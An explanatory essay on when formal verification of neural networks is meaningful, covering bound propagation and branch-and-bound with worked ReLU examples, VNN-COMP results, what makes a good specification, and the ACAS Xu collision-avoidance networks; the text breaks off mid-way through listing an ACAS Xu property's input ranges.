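# When formal verification of neural networks is meaningful: tasks with a precise specification and open-ended generation

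## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated range, or finding an input on which it fails. Engineers verified ordinary software and hardware this way long before they tried it on networks. In 2017, the existing tools built for networks could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then proved properties of networks with 300 units each. Since 2020, research groups have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP.

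The value of such a proof depends on the property it establishes. We can specify the correct output exactly for a network that copies a decision table or imitates a slow calculation, but nobody has written down which outputs are correct for networks that generate text or images.

### The problem and its notation

After training, a neural network's weights are fixed, and the network is a function f that maps one list of numbers to another. An image classifier, for example, can take a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers and return one score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is called active when its input is positive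 and inactive when its input is negative.

Testing runs f on some inputs and looks at the answers. Verification makes a claim about all the inputs in a domain, which usually contains infinitely many. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the form of claim that verifiers typically accept:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P defines the input domain, and the postcondition Q is the condition the output must meet. Both are usually sets of linear inequalities, such as "every input lies between 0 and 1" or "the first output is larger than the second". A counterexample is an input x that satisfies P but whose output f(x) violates Q. The verifier has to find a counterexample or show that none exists.

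Quite different requirements fit this form. One is that a network that looks up positions in a database is never off by more than a fixed amount. Another is local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged or nearly unchanged. Others fit less easily. The requirement that a larger input never produces a smaller output involves comparing two runs of the network, and the competition's file format had no direct way to express that until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

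A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if it settles every question, given enough time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the makers of the French tool PyRAT claim both properties for ReLU networks. An incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown", but according to *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* such tools are typically sound, so their proofs can still be trusted. Soundness is the property that matters for safety. SobolBox, another entrant, samples a network's outputs and reports success when no output in the range it has seen would violate the specification. Its maker calls those reports "high-confidence but unsound", which is also true of testing in general.

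### A worked example

Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The input domain is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 and the property is f(x) ≤ 1.5. The property is true because the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. A verification program has to establish this without trying every x.

The crudest method pushes intervals through the network. If x lies in [0, 2], then ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2, so f(x) lies in [−1, 2]. This range is correct, but its upper bound is too loose to prove the required bound of 1.5. The upper bound combines the first unit's largest value, which needs x = 2, with the second unit's smallest value, which needs x ≤ 1, and no single x meets both conditions.

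Splitting the domain at x = 1 fixes this. On [0, 1], the second ReLU is inactive, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. On [1, 2], both ReLUs are active, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The property holds on both pieces, and together they cover the domain, which completes the proof.

The cut helped because both ReLUs are active on [1, 2], so the network is a linear formula there and the two x's cancel. Plain intervals on [1, 2] still give [0, 2]. A program that uses only plain intervals can also succeed, but only by cutting again, into [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2], which each give an upper bound of exactly 1.5. On this half of the domain, a piece of width w gives an upper bound of 1 + w, so proving f(x) ≤ 1.01 would take a hundred pieces. No finite number of pieces would prove f(x) ≤ 1, although that is also true.

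This calculation uses the same two techniques as the best current verifiers, bound propagation and branch-and-bound. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a shape that encloses the network's possible values. This is sound because, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains in general terms, each step guarantees that every true output lies inside the computed shape, so any property that holds for the whole shape holds for the network. Branch-and-bound handles cases where the shape is too large to prove the property. The verifier computes bounds for a piece of the problem, discards the piece if the bounds satisfy the property, and otherwise splits it in two and tries again. Many tools first search for a counterexample, since one failing input disproves the property.

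Tighter shapes reduce the number of splits needed. A zonotope represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, so it preserves the dependence of both ReLUs on the same x. If x is written as 1 + e, with e between −1 and 1, the first ReLU is exactly 1 + e, and the second lies between e/2 and e/2 + 1/2. Subtracting the second from the first puts f(x) in [0, 1.5], which is just tight enough to prove the property without splitting.

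Linear bound propagation, the basis of the tool α,β-CROWN, can do even better on this example. It bounds the second ReLU from below with a line, using the fact that ReLU(x − 1) is at least a(x − 1) for any slope a between 0 and 1. So f(x) ≤ x − a(x − 1), whose largest value on the domain is 2 − a. This bound falls from a useless 2 at slope 0 to the true maximum, 1, at slope 1. On a real network no single set of slopes is perfect, so α,β-CROWN searches for good ones by gradient ascent before it starts splitting the problem into cases.

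Could one have saved the trouble and tested f at a thousand points? For this f, yes. But add three more ReLUs to the network:

2000 × [ReLU(x − 1.5005) − 2 ReLU(x − 1.501) + ReLU(x − 1.5015)]

This term is zero except on an interval one thousandth wide, where it rises to 1 and lifts the output to 2. Tests at every multiple of 0.002 from 0 to 2 would all pass. A thousand random tests would miss the violation about 78% of the time. A spike like this is much easier to miss when the network has thousands of inputs instead of one.

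### Why proofs are hard to get

Verification can fail because nobody can say precisely what the network should do, which leaves no property worth proving. It can also fail because a worthwhile property is too hard to prove. Better algorithms and faster chips help only with the second problem.

The second problem is hard because verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues showed. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but no known method solves them quickly in every case. Once we fix which ReLUs are active and which are inactive, the network is linear, and linear programming can quickly decide whether that pattern contains a counterexample. The difficulty is the number of patterns, since 300 ReLUs allow 2^300 of them, or about 10^90.

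The other half of the argument encodes 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, as a network. 3-SAT requires choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true, where a clause looks like "A, or not B, or C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For that clause, the unit ReLU(B − A − C) equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Further units penalise any input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the property "at least one clause is always false" is then a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The 2026 competition tested verification tools on such networks, for which the designer knew every answer in advance, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

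NP-completeness describes the worst case, and problems in practice are often easier. Four tools solved all 100 of those puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many ReLUs, because a unit that stays active or stays inactive over the whole domain needs no case split. In larger networks, more units remain undecided. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the hardness result as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but not complete.

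The number of inputs also matters, because halving the range of each one produces 32 boxes for five inputs but 2^3072 boxes for the 3,072 inputs of a small picture. Tools therefore use different strategies for different tasks. For example, PyRAT splits the input domain on small problems and switches to splitting on ReLUs when the network is larger.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is the best guide to the current scale of neural network verification. In 2026, thirteen tools ran on rented cloud machines of equal cost, usually with a few minutes at most for each question. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that looks for a counterexample, computes bounds once and never splits, settled 1,551. The difference roughly measures what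 branch-and-bound and years of tuning have added.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tasks, from the figures of Ladner and colleagues.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generator with a distance check | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
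| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classification, 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification, 200 labels | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification, VGG-16 network | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled all but one question about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, where only five inputs vary. It left more than a third of the questions open on transformers a thousandth of that size. The transformers were harder partly because more inputs vary, partly because their arithmetic is more complicated, and partly because their test set excluded every case that a basic method could easily prove.

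The bottom row also has a narrow scope. It reports 18 proofs out of 18 for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, as it was the year before. Nobody has proved anything about VGG-16 on all possible photographs. These proofs cover only small disturbances around particular pictures, and some of them let only a single pixel change.

One benchmark uses existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder for verifiers to prove. Difficulty therefore depends partly on how a network is built, and a developer who wants proofs can train a network to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers by methods meant to make proofs easier, and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions. It still ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of those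 for one network.

Language models are mostly beyond this range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guarantees for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but these cover the attention calculation in its first two layers, not the text it generates. In the second layer, with perturbations of 0.001, the paper's method certified 47.9% of queries of one type, compared with 0.2% for the older CROWN method.

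### From the proof to the running program

A finished proof applies to a slightly different object from the network that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers check a copy of the network translated into an exchange format, ONNX. This format has no formal semantics. For example, its documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence.

Many verification algorithms reason about real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round the rest. In standard double precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up long lists of products, and the order of addition can change with the chip and the software library. Rounding won't affect a property that holds by a wide margin, but one that holds by only a ten-millionth may fail on the actual machine despite a valid proof. A few tools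 account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor. When a tool doesn't, it is sensible to prove a slightly stronger property than one needs.

The competition's organisers met the same difficulty when they judged counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample even if it violated the property only within a small tolerance, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A violation that appeared only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned points, but no longer counted against another tool's proof. The organisers concede that results in borderline cases depend on the environment they chose.

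Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it handled counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a false report of a proof would probably go unnoticed there. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs were correct. The organisers' longer-term remedy is to require each tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

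Suppose a sound tool proves that f(x) ≤ 1.5 for the network that actually runs. A network that returns 0 for every input also satisfies this property, as does one that always returns minus a million. The proof shows that the network satisfies the property, but not that the property was the right one to check.

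## What makes a specification good enough to verify against

A specification is a precise statement that determines, for any input in its range, whether a given output satisfies it. A bad specification is harder to notice than a missing one, because a proof against it can still be valid. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues call verification "most meaningful" when the specification is high-quality. They wrote their survey because researchers were building more and more verifiers for neural networks but had published surprisingly little on what to verify.

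### What a specification is not

Developers of a neural network always have a training set, which lists inputs with the output wanted for each but doesn't specify the output for any other input. A set of 50,000 labelled colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels leaves out nearly all of the roughly 10^7398 possible pictures of that size. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a report on fitting machine learning into the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, rejects the training set as a substitute for a specification because it is incomplete in this way. The report adds that nobody can guarantee the examples are representative, and that dangerous situations are often rare in them.

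A loss function is the number that training tries to make small. It is usually an average error over the training examples:

(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the desired output for input xᵢ, and L measures how far the network's output is from yᵢ. An average loss of 0.02 over 1,000 examples may mean a loss of 0.02 on every example, or a loss of 20 on one example and none on the rest. The difference matters a great deal if the network steers a car. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, point out that formal methods usually state goals as conditions that are either true or false, while machine learning states them as a loss to reduce.

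A benchmark score is the share of test examples that the network gets right. A score of 99% on 10,000 pictures means 100 known failures, and it doesn't guarantee that the network will get the next picture right. ISO 26262 requires engineers to examine every failed test, since they can remove any software error they know about. People who train networks normally accept some failures.

People easily understand informal requirements, such as "stop for pedestrians", because they fill in the gaps without noticing. Turning one into a specification exposes the gaps. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes the resulting conversations. The engineer asks whether the specification should allow some behaviour, and the client has never thought about that situation. The verifier checks only the written version, so later proofs won't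 catch a mistake made at this stage.

The car-industry report estimated how a missing specification limits the checking methods that ISO 26262 recommends, giving double weight to the strongly recommended ones. With no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods become unusable, even if engineers can understand the program. With a specification but a program nobody can understand, as is usual with a neural network, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do.

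### One right answer, or many

Meeting a total specification means doing the task correctly. A partial specification states one necessary requirement and leaves the rest unspecified. "The output list is as long as the input list" is a partial specification of sorting.

A specification can be total, meaning that it covers everything the user cares about, whether it accepts one output or many. A functional specification accepts exactly one output for each input, while a relational specification accepts any output that stands in the right relation to the input. For example, a school timetable must give every class its hours, without putting a teacher in two rooms at once or two classes in the same room at once. Thousands of timetables may satisfy these rules. If the rules include everything the school cares about, any of those timetables will do, and the specification is both relational and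 total.

The literature doesn't always separate these ideas. The car-industry report calls a specification complete only if it admits exactly one output for each legal input, so by its definition the timetable rules are partial. That definition would make every task with several good answers look impossible to specify. Timetables and poems both have many good answers, so something else must make poems hard to specify.

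### Four conditions for a meaningful proof

The following four conditions are a working test of whether a property is worth proving, drawn from objections that recur in the literature. No standards body has published such a test.

1. Someone wrote the property independently of the network.
2. The property decides the matter for every input in the domain.
3. The domain covers the inputs that the network will meet in use.
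4. Satisfying the property gives the user something they need.

A specification should be independent of the network being verified, because a proof that a network agrees with itself would be worthless. Galois notes that with old software the system itself often serves as the specification, so any change counts as an error. If a table was written before the network was trained, a proof that the network agrees with it could be very valuable.

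The domain can be too large as well as too small. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that never occur in operation. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that an overly broad model of rush-hour traffic would produce too many spurious bug reports for verification to be useful.

Square root passes the test. The equation y² = x alone isn't enough, because it accepts −3 as the root of 9, so the specification also needs y ≥ 0. That leaves one right answer. A ReLU network cannot hit it everywhere, since its graph consists of straight pieces and the graph of the square root is curved, so a sensible specification allows a small error:

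|f(x) − √x| ≤ 0.01 for all x from 0 to 100

To express the property |f(x) − √x| ≤ 0.01 as linear inequalities, we can cut the domain into short intervals [a, b] and require √b − 0.01 ≤ f(x) ≤ √a + 0.01 on each, which implies the property. About 2,000 intervals leave the network some room between the bounds. This specification is good enough to verify against because the definition of a square root doesn't depend on the network, the formula determines whether each output is acceptable, the user can say which numbers they will enter, and they want an accurate root.

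Sorting also has a specification good enough to verify against, even when ties allow more than one correct output. Suppose a program sorts people by age, and Ann and Bob are both 30 while Cal is 25. Both "Cal, Ann, Bob" and "Cal, Bob, Ann" are correct, because the specification requires only that the output contain exactly the same records as the input and that the ages never decrease. This is too weak for someone who needs ties to stay in their original order, but adding that requirement leaves a single correct output. Seshia and Desai's survey mentions sorting as a task where the specifications used for ordinary programs also apply to networks.

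"Is this a cat?" is not a good enough specification because nobody can write a formula that decides the question from the pixels, even though the concept existed long before the network and a correct answer is useful. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, calls specifying when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat "incredibly challenging". The set of valid inputs is just as hard to define. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying vision systems with simulators, observes that every grid of pixel values is technically an image, though few of them make sense and nobody can describe which. Human judges could label almost any photograph, but a verifier needs a rule that also covers all the pictures nobody has looked at.

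"Write a moving poem" is a poor specification to verify against. Two readers can disagree about whether a poem is moving without either being mistaken, so it is unclear what a formula should capture. A program could check for fourteen lines and a rhyme scheme, but a dull poem could meet both requirements.

### Properties that a useless system satisfies

A useless program can satisfy a precise specification. Suppose the specification requires that a program never print an insult, where "insult" means any word on a fixed list. This property is defined independently of the program, has a definite answer in every case, and covers every possible input. But a program that prints nothing satisfies it, and a verifier would prove this immediately.

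Properties that researchers take seriously have the same weakness. A classifier that calls every picture a cat is perfectly robust, because no change to a picture can alter its answer. Seshia and Desai's survey gives this specification for a car's emergency braking system:

G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

The G means "at every moment", so the formula requires the car to be more than a distance Δ from any obstacle whenever it is moving. A car that never moves satisfies the formula. In *A Tale of Two Oracles*, a talk on defining when AI systems are safe, Manino makes the more general point that popular safety properties only specify what a system must not do.

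Every network trivially satisfies a specification of the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) if no input satisfies P. For example, someone who accidentally swaps two bounds, and so asks about inputs that are at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, will get an instant proof.

Before trusting a proof, it helps to imagine the simplest system that would satisfy the property. If that system is useless, the proof needs support from other evidence. For a classifier, test accuracy can provide it. With ten equally common labels, a classifier that always answers "cat" scores 10%, so a network that scores 95% and is provably robust around many test pictures must be doing more than repeating one answer. For the car, we could add a requirement that it eventually reaches its destination, which computer scientists call a liveness property.

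Weak properties can still be useful. Galois gives the example of the Rust programming language's borrow checker, which guarantees that a program will not cause memory errors. An empty program also meets that guarantee, but programmers value the guarantee because they have other reasons to believe their program does something useful, and because memory errors can do serious damage.

### The requirements paradox

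There is a simple argument that the whole project of verifying neural networks is confused:

1. Engineers use machine learning where nobody can write a specification.
2. Formal verification needs a specification.
3. So nobody can formally verify a learned system.

Many people in the field have noticed that a task we can specify fully may not need a neural network. Bollig remarks that if we could write down what makes a picture a dog or a cat, we probably wouldn't need one. Manino calls this the "requirements paradox" and argues that with a full set of requirements, we could just use the oracle, which supplies the right output for any input. The car-industry report requires developers to assess whether an ordinary program could do the job acceptably and, if so, to write one. Under this rule, a team may use learning to detect pedestrians within 10 metres but should program the detection of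 obstacles within 10 metres, because that task could be specified precisely, according to the report.

The second premise is hard to dispute. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that most verification efforts need a specification that reflects the requirements, largely regardless of technique.

The first premise is false as a general claim, because a task can have a specification even when no one has a general algorithm for it. For example, the rules for a valid timetable fit on one page, and checking a finished timetable against them is quick, but finding one may take a very long search. Cordeiro and colleagues report the traditional view in slightly different words, which refer to a missing algorithm and not a missing specification. They say people use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other.

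Even an exact algorithm may be impractical. A physical simulation might take hours to run when the user needs an answer in a second, and an aircraft's computer may have too little memory for a table that lists the right advice for every situation. In both cases a network can replace the slow or large implementation, and the original still defines the correct output. The car-industry rule allows this, since a table that doesn't fit into memory would not be an acceptable program.

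Manino describes one such case, which he calls the "equivalence paradox". Developers often shrink a large network after training, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. The large network is then the oracle for the small one, but running it takes a lot of computation. Comparing the two is worthwhile because behaviour can change in ways that accuracy alone doesn't show. In Manino's results for a small network that classifies iris flowers, one robustness property held at 6 bits, failed at 7 and held again at 8.

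A slow reference doesn't make verification easy, though, because no one can run a simulation on every input in the domain. The square root was convenient because it always increases, so its values at a and b bound its values at every point in between. A simulator whose inner workings nobody has analysed gives no such bounds, and running it on more inputs only tests more individual points.

The conclusion is also too strong, because a task that can't be fully specified may still have partial specifications. Bollig's own reply to the paradox is that we can formalise robustness and fairness without being able to formalise "dog". The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that if engineers trained a network because nobody could specify the task, nobody can prove that the network does the task correctly. I see no way around that conclusion, and the published replies mostly address a different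 question.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry think that specifying a learned component is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human, so they propose specifying the whole system instead. For example, a rule that a car must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving doesn't mention pedestrians or neural networks. Such a rule gives engineers a clear goal but doesn't specify what the network must do. Seshia and Desai concede in their survey that when they worked backwards from such a rule to the camera network, the resulting constraints only showed them where to search for counterexamples.

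### Most software has no specification either

An essay by Galois argues that the problem extends well beyond machine learning. It says that verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be absurdly expensive, but that we know roughly how to do it because other people have already verified a compiler. We don't know how to verify a web browser, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

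The essay's best evidence is the PDF file format. PDF has a maintained published standard, many independent implementations and a vast number of example files. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it in a project for DARPA, the American military research agency. Some files in a large collection were clearly good and some were clearly malicious, but nobody could tell which most of them were. PDF readers are designed to open broken files rather than reject them, and each program repairs mistakes in its own way, so two programs may interpret the same file differently. The finished specification matched neither what PDF software does nor what Galois thought it should do.

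According to the essay, useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They also describe a clear boundary between the system and the outside world, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system kernels, the best-known successes of formal verification, have specifications like this. Most other systems don't, so if AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects people to verify every compiler and kernel quickly and then get stuck.

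This is one company's experience with its clients, and the essay presents its central claim as a hypothesis. Still, it weakens the idea that learning itself makes a system unverifiable. For example, a network that computes square roots is easier to specify than a hand-written web browser.

### What people verify in practice

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that researchers verify into three classes, and each class does differently on the four conditions.

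Geometric properties concern the region around known data points, with no appeal to what the data mean. Local robustness is the main one:

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here x̂ is a fixed input, such as one photograph, and ε and δ are small numbers. Another geometric property requires two networks to give similar outputs near the same input. Such properties are precise and don't require a definition of a concept like "cat", but their domain is very different from the inputs a network receives in use. Nobody has a mathematical description of the images a camera will produce, so researchers commonly use small regions around the training examples instead, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them.

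Hyper-properties, as Cordeiro and colleagues use the term, require guarantees for any input. This solves the problem of coverage but can make a specification too strict. Suppose we require that changing each pixel in a picture by up to a hundredth of its range never changes the picture's label. A hundred such changes can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, or any picture into any other, so only a classifier that gives every picture the same label satisfies the property. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker versions, including one that lets the label change where the network is close to undecided.

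Seshia and colleagues use "hyperproperty" in an older sense, for properties that we can only check by comparing several runs of a system. One of their examples is monotonicity in a network that decides on loans. If two applicants differ only in income, the network should not accept the one who earns less and refuse the one who earns more. Some fairness properties also require comparing applicants. These properties are useful because we can state them without knowing which loans the bank should approve.

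People who understand the task write domain-specific properties, usually as permitted ranges for the inputs and outputs. The engineers behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system wrote nine, including one that says the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Domain-specific properties are the most likely to meet all four conditions, though each typically covers only part of the task.

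### From concepts to lists of numbers

Even a good specification has to be in a form the verifier accepts. People write requirements about metres, aircraft and pedestrians, but a network receives a list of numbers, often rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the real-world quantities and objects with proofs about the network's numbers.

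Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's sideways position is never wrong by more than 0.25. A network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road. That follows if the network has this property whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre:

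−1.25 < f(s, r) + 2s − r < 1.25

The expression 2s − r is the current reading plus the latest movement, so it predicts where the car will be next if it keeps drifting at the same rate. The network's correction must bring that prediction to within 1.25 metres of the centre. Sensor errors can make the prediction wrong by up to 0.75 metres, and the wind can add up to 1 metre. The total is 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres, which is the distance from the centre to the edge of the road. So a car that is on the road stays on it, and its next reading is again within 3.25 metres of the centre. The proof about the car therefore guarantees that the domain covers actual use.

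The network never sees metres, however. The software rescales each reading from the range −4 to 4 into the range 0 to 1. The verifier has to look for rescaled readings x0 and x1 between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and an output y0, such that either of these holds:

16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75

16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25

If neither inequality has a solution, the network has the required property. A road engineer could check the version in metres, but would struggle to see what the two inequalities have to do with a road. Vehicle, the tool that Daggitt and colleagues built, generates the inequalities automatically from the version in metres. This also saves people from writing the same property separately for training, verification and the proof about the car.

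Specifications become harder to read as inputs get larger. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a one-line robustness formula for small pictures of handwritten digits takes a couple of thousand lines in the verifiers' standard format. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes another specification tool, calls such files cumbersome to write and even harder to read and maintain. A wrong requirement is likely to go unnoticed in a specification that nobody can read.

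Rescaling can also introduce meaningless inputs. Suppose the software encodes a form's yes-or-no question with "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Verifiers commonly treat the input as any number from 0 to 1, so they may report a counterexample at 0.97, which no applicant could enter. Listing the two permitted values separately avoids this, but each such list makes verification take more computation.

Better tools can solve these translation problems, such as converting metres into numbers between 0 and 1. But there is no known formula for deciding whether a grid of pixels shows a pedestrian. The car-industry report gives a sufficient condition: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. This doesn't cover a person in a wheelchair. The report also gives a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, but this doesn't rule out most dogs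 or letterboxes. To apply the sufficient condition to a picture, a computer would first need definitions of "leg", "arm" and "head", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". The report calls this the grounding problem.

*CAMUS* proposes generating the pictures in a simulator, whose settings record where each pedestrian stands, so that nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The resulting definition is only as good as the simulator. A network whose inputs are already distances, angles and speeds doesn't need a simulator for this purpose.

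## Networks that compress a table of decisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it takes the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and recommends a turn. Its designers computed the recommendations in advance and stored them in a large table. A network that replaces this table has a reference function that predates it, which makes the network one of the best candidates for a meaningful proof.

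### From a table to 45 networks

The table comes from dynamic programming. The designers set penalties for collisions and for disruptive alerts, and model how the two aircraft may move over the next second. In simplified form, the score of action a in situation s then follows from the scores one second later:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, with penalties counted as negative. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A computer solves these equations for every situation on a grid.

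A situation has seven parts: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (the drone is free to carry on), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

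Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Deleting grid points where the scores vary smoothly shrank it 180-fold, to 120 million situations with five scores each, but it still took up just over 2 gigabytes. They wanted to use less than 120 megabytes so that the system could run on older aircraft computers, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

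The first network had about 600,000 parameters and needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up an answer in the table. The next design used 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five variables that describe the situation as inputs. Only one network has to run for a given situation, so this design is slightly faster than the table.

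A network can copy the table's scores closely and still give different advice from the table. Suppose the best advisory scores 10 and the runner-up scores 9. A network that outputs 9.4 and 9.6 picks the wrong advisory, and one that outputs 10.6 and 8.4 picks the right one, yet both have a squared error of 0.36 on each score. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss that further penalizes underestimating the best score or overestimating any of the others. Where the table recommends a turn, a network trained with ordinary squared error matched it 72–74% of the time, depending on the turn. The asymmetric loss raised this to 90–94%.

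### What the table specifies

The obvious specification requires the network to pick the table's advisory at every grid point. It is precise and finite but incomplete, because the rest of the system also uses the scores.

Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu considers several situations the aircraft might be in, weights them by how likely they are, and picks the advisory with the best average score. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, "clear of conflict" scores 0 and a strong left turn scores −1. In the other, they score −20 and −2. The averages are −10 and −1.5, so the system recommends the turn. Now suppose a network copies everything correctly except the −20, which it outputs as −2.1. Its scores still favor the table's advisory in each situation, but the average for "clear of conflict" rises to −1.05, so the system recommends "clear of conflict" instead.

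The size of the table points the same way. Five advisories fit into three bits, so a table of the best advisories alone would take up about 45 megabytes. That is already below the 120-megabyte target, and nobody would need a network. The networks are there to compress the scores, and a specification that covers them is:

|f_a(s) − Q(s, a)| ≤ ε for every grid point s and advisory a

Here f_a(s) is the network's score for advisory a. If this holds, no weighted average is off by more than ε, so the recommendation can change only when the two best averages are within 2ε of each other. Julian and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 0.923 for the large network, but this is an average, so it doesn't bound the error in each score.

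Real measurements almost never fall on the grid, and the table specifies nothing between grid points until someone adds an interpolation rule. ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, which gives an answer for every input in the table's range, but the answers change abruptly at places that have no physical meaning. If the table gives "strong left" at 1,000 feet and "clear of conflict" at 2,000 feet, the rule switches at 1,500 feet. A network that switches at 1,480 feet violates the specification between 1,480 and 1,500 feet, though nobody would call that a fault.

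A network of ReLUs is continuous, so it can't reproduce a sudden jump in the scores. Julian and colleagues had this problem with a penalty that the table applies to "clear of conflict" when the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a region, and the networks blurred that edge. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code subtract it afterwards. The networks then matched the table better, but a proof about their scores is a proof about intermediate results, because other software adjusts the scores before they are compared.

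### The engineers' own properties

When Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, they tested the 45 networks against ten properties written by hand rather than against the table. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, the reverse of the convention above.

Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. The network must not then give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input ranges are:

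1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ bearing ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960

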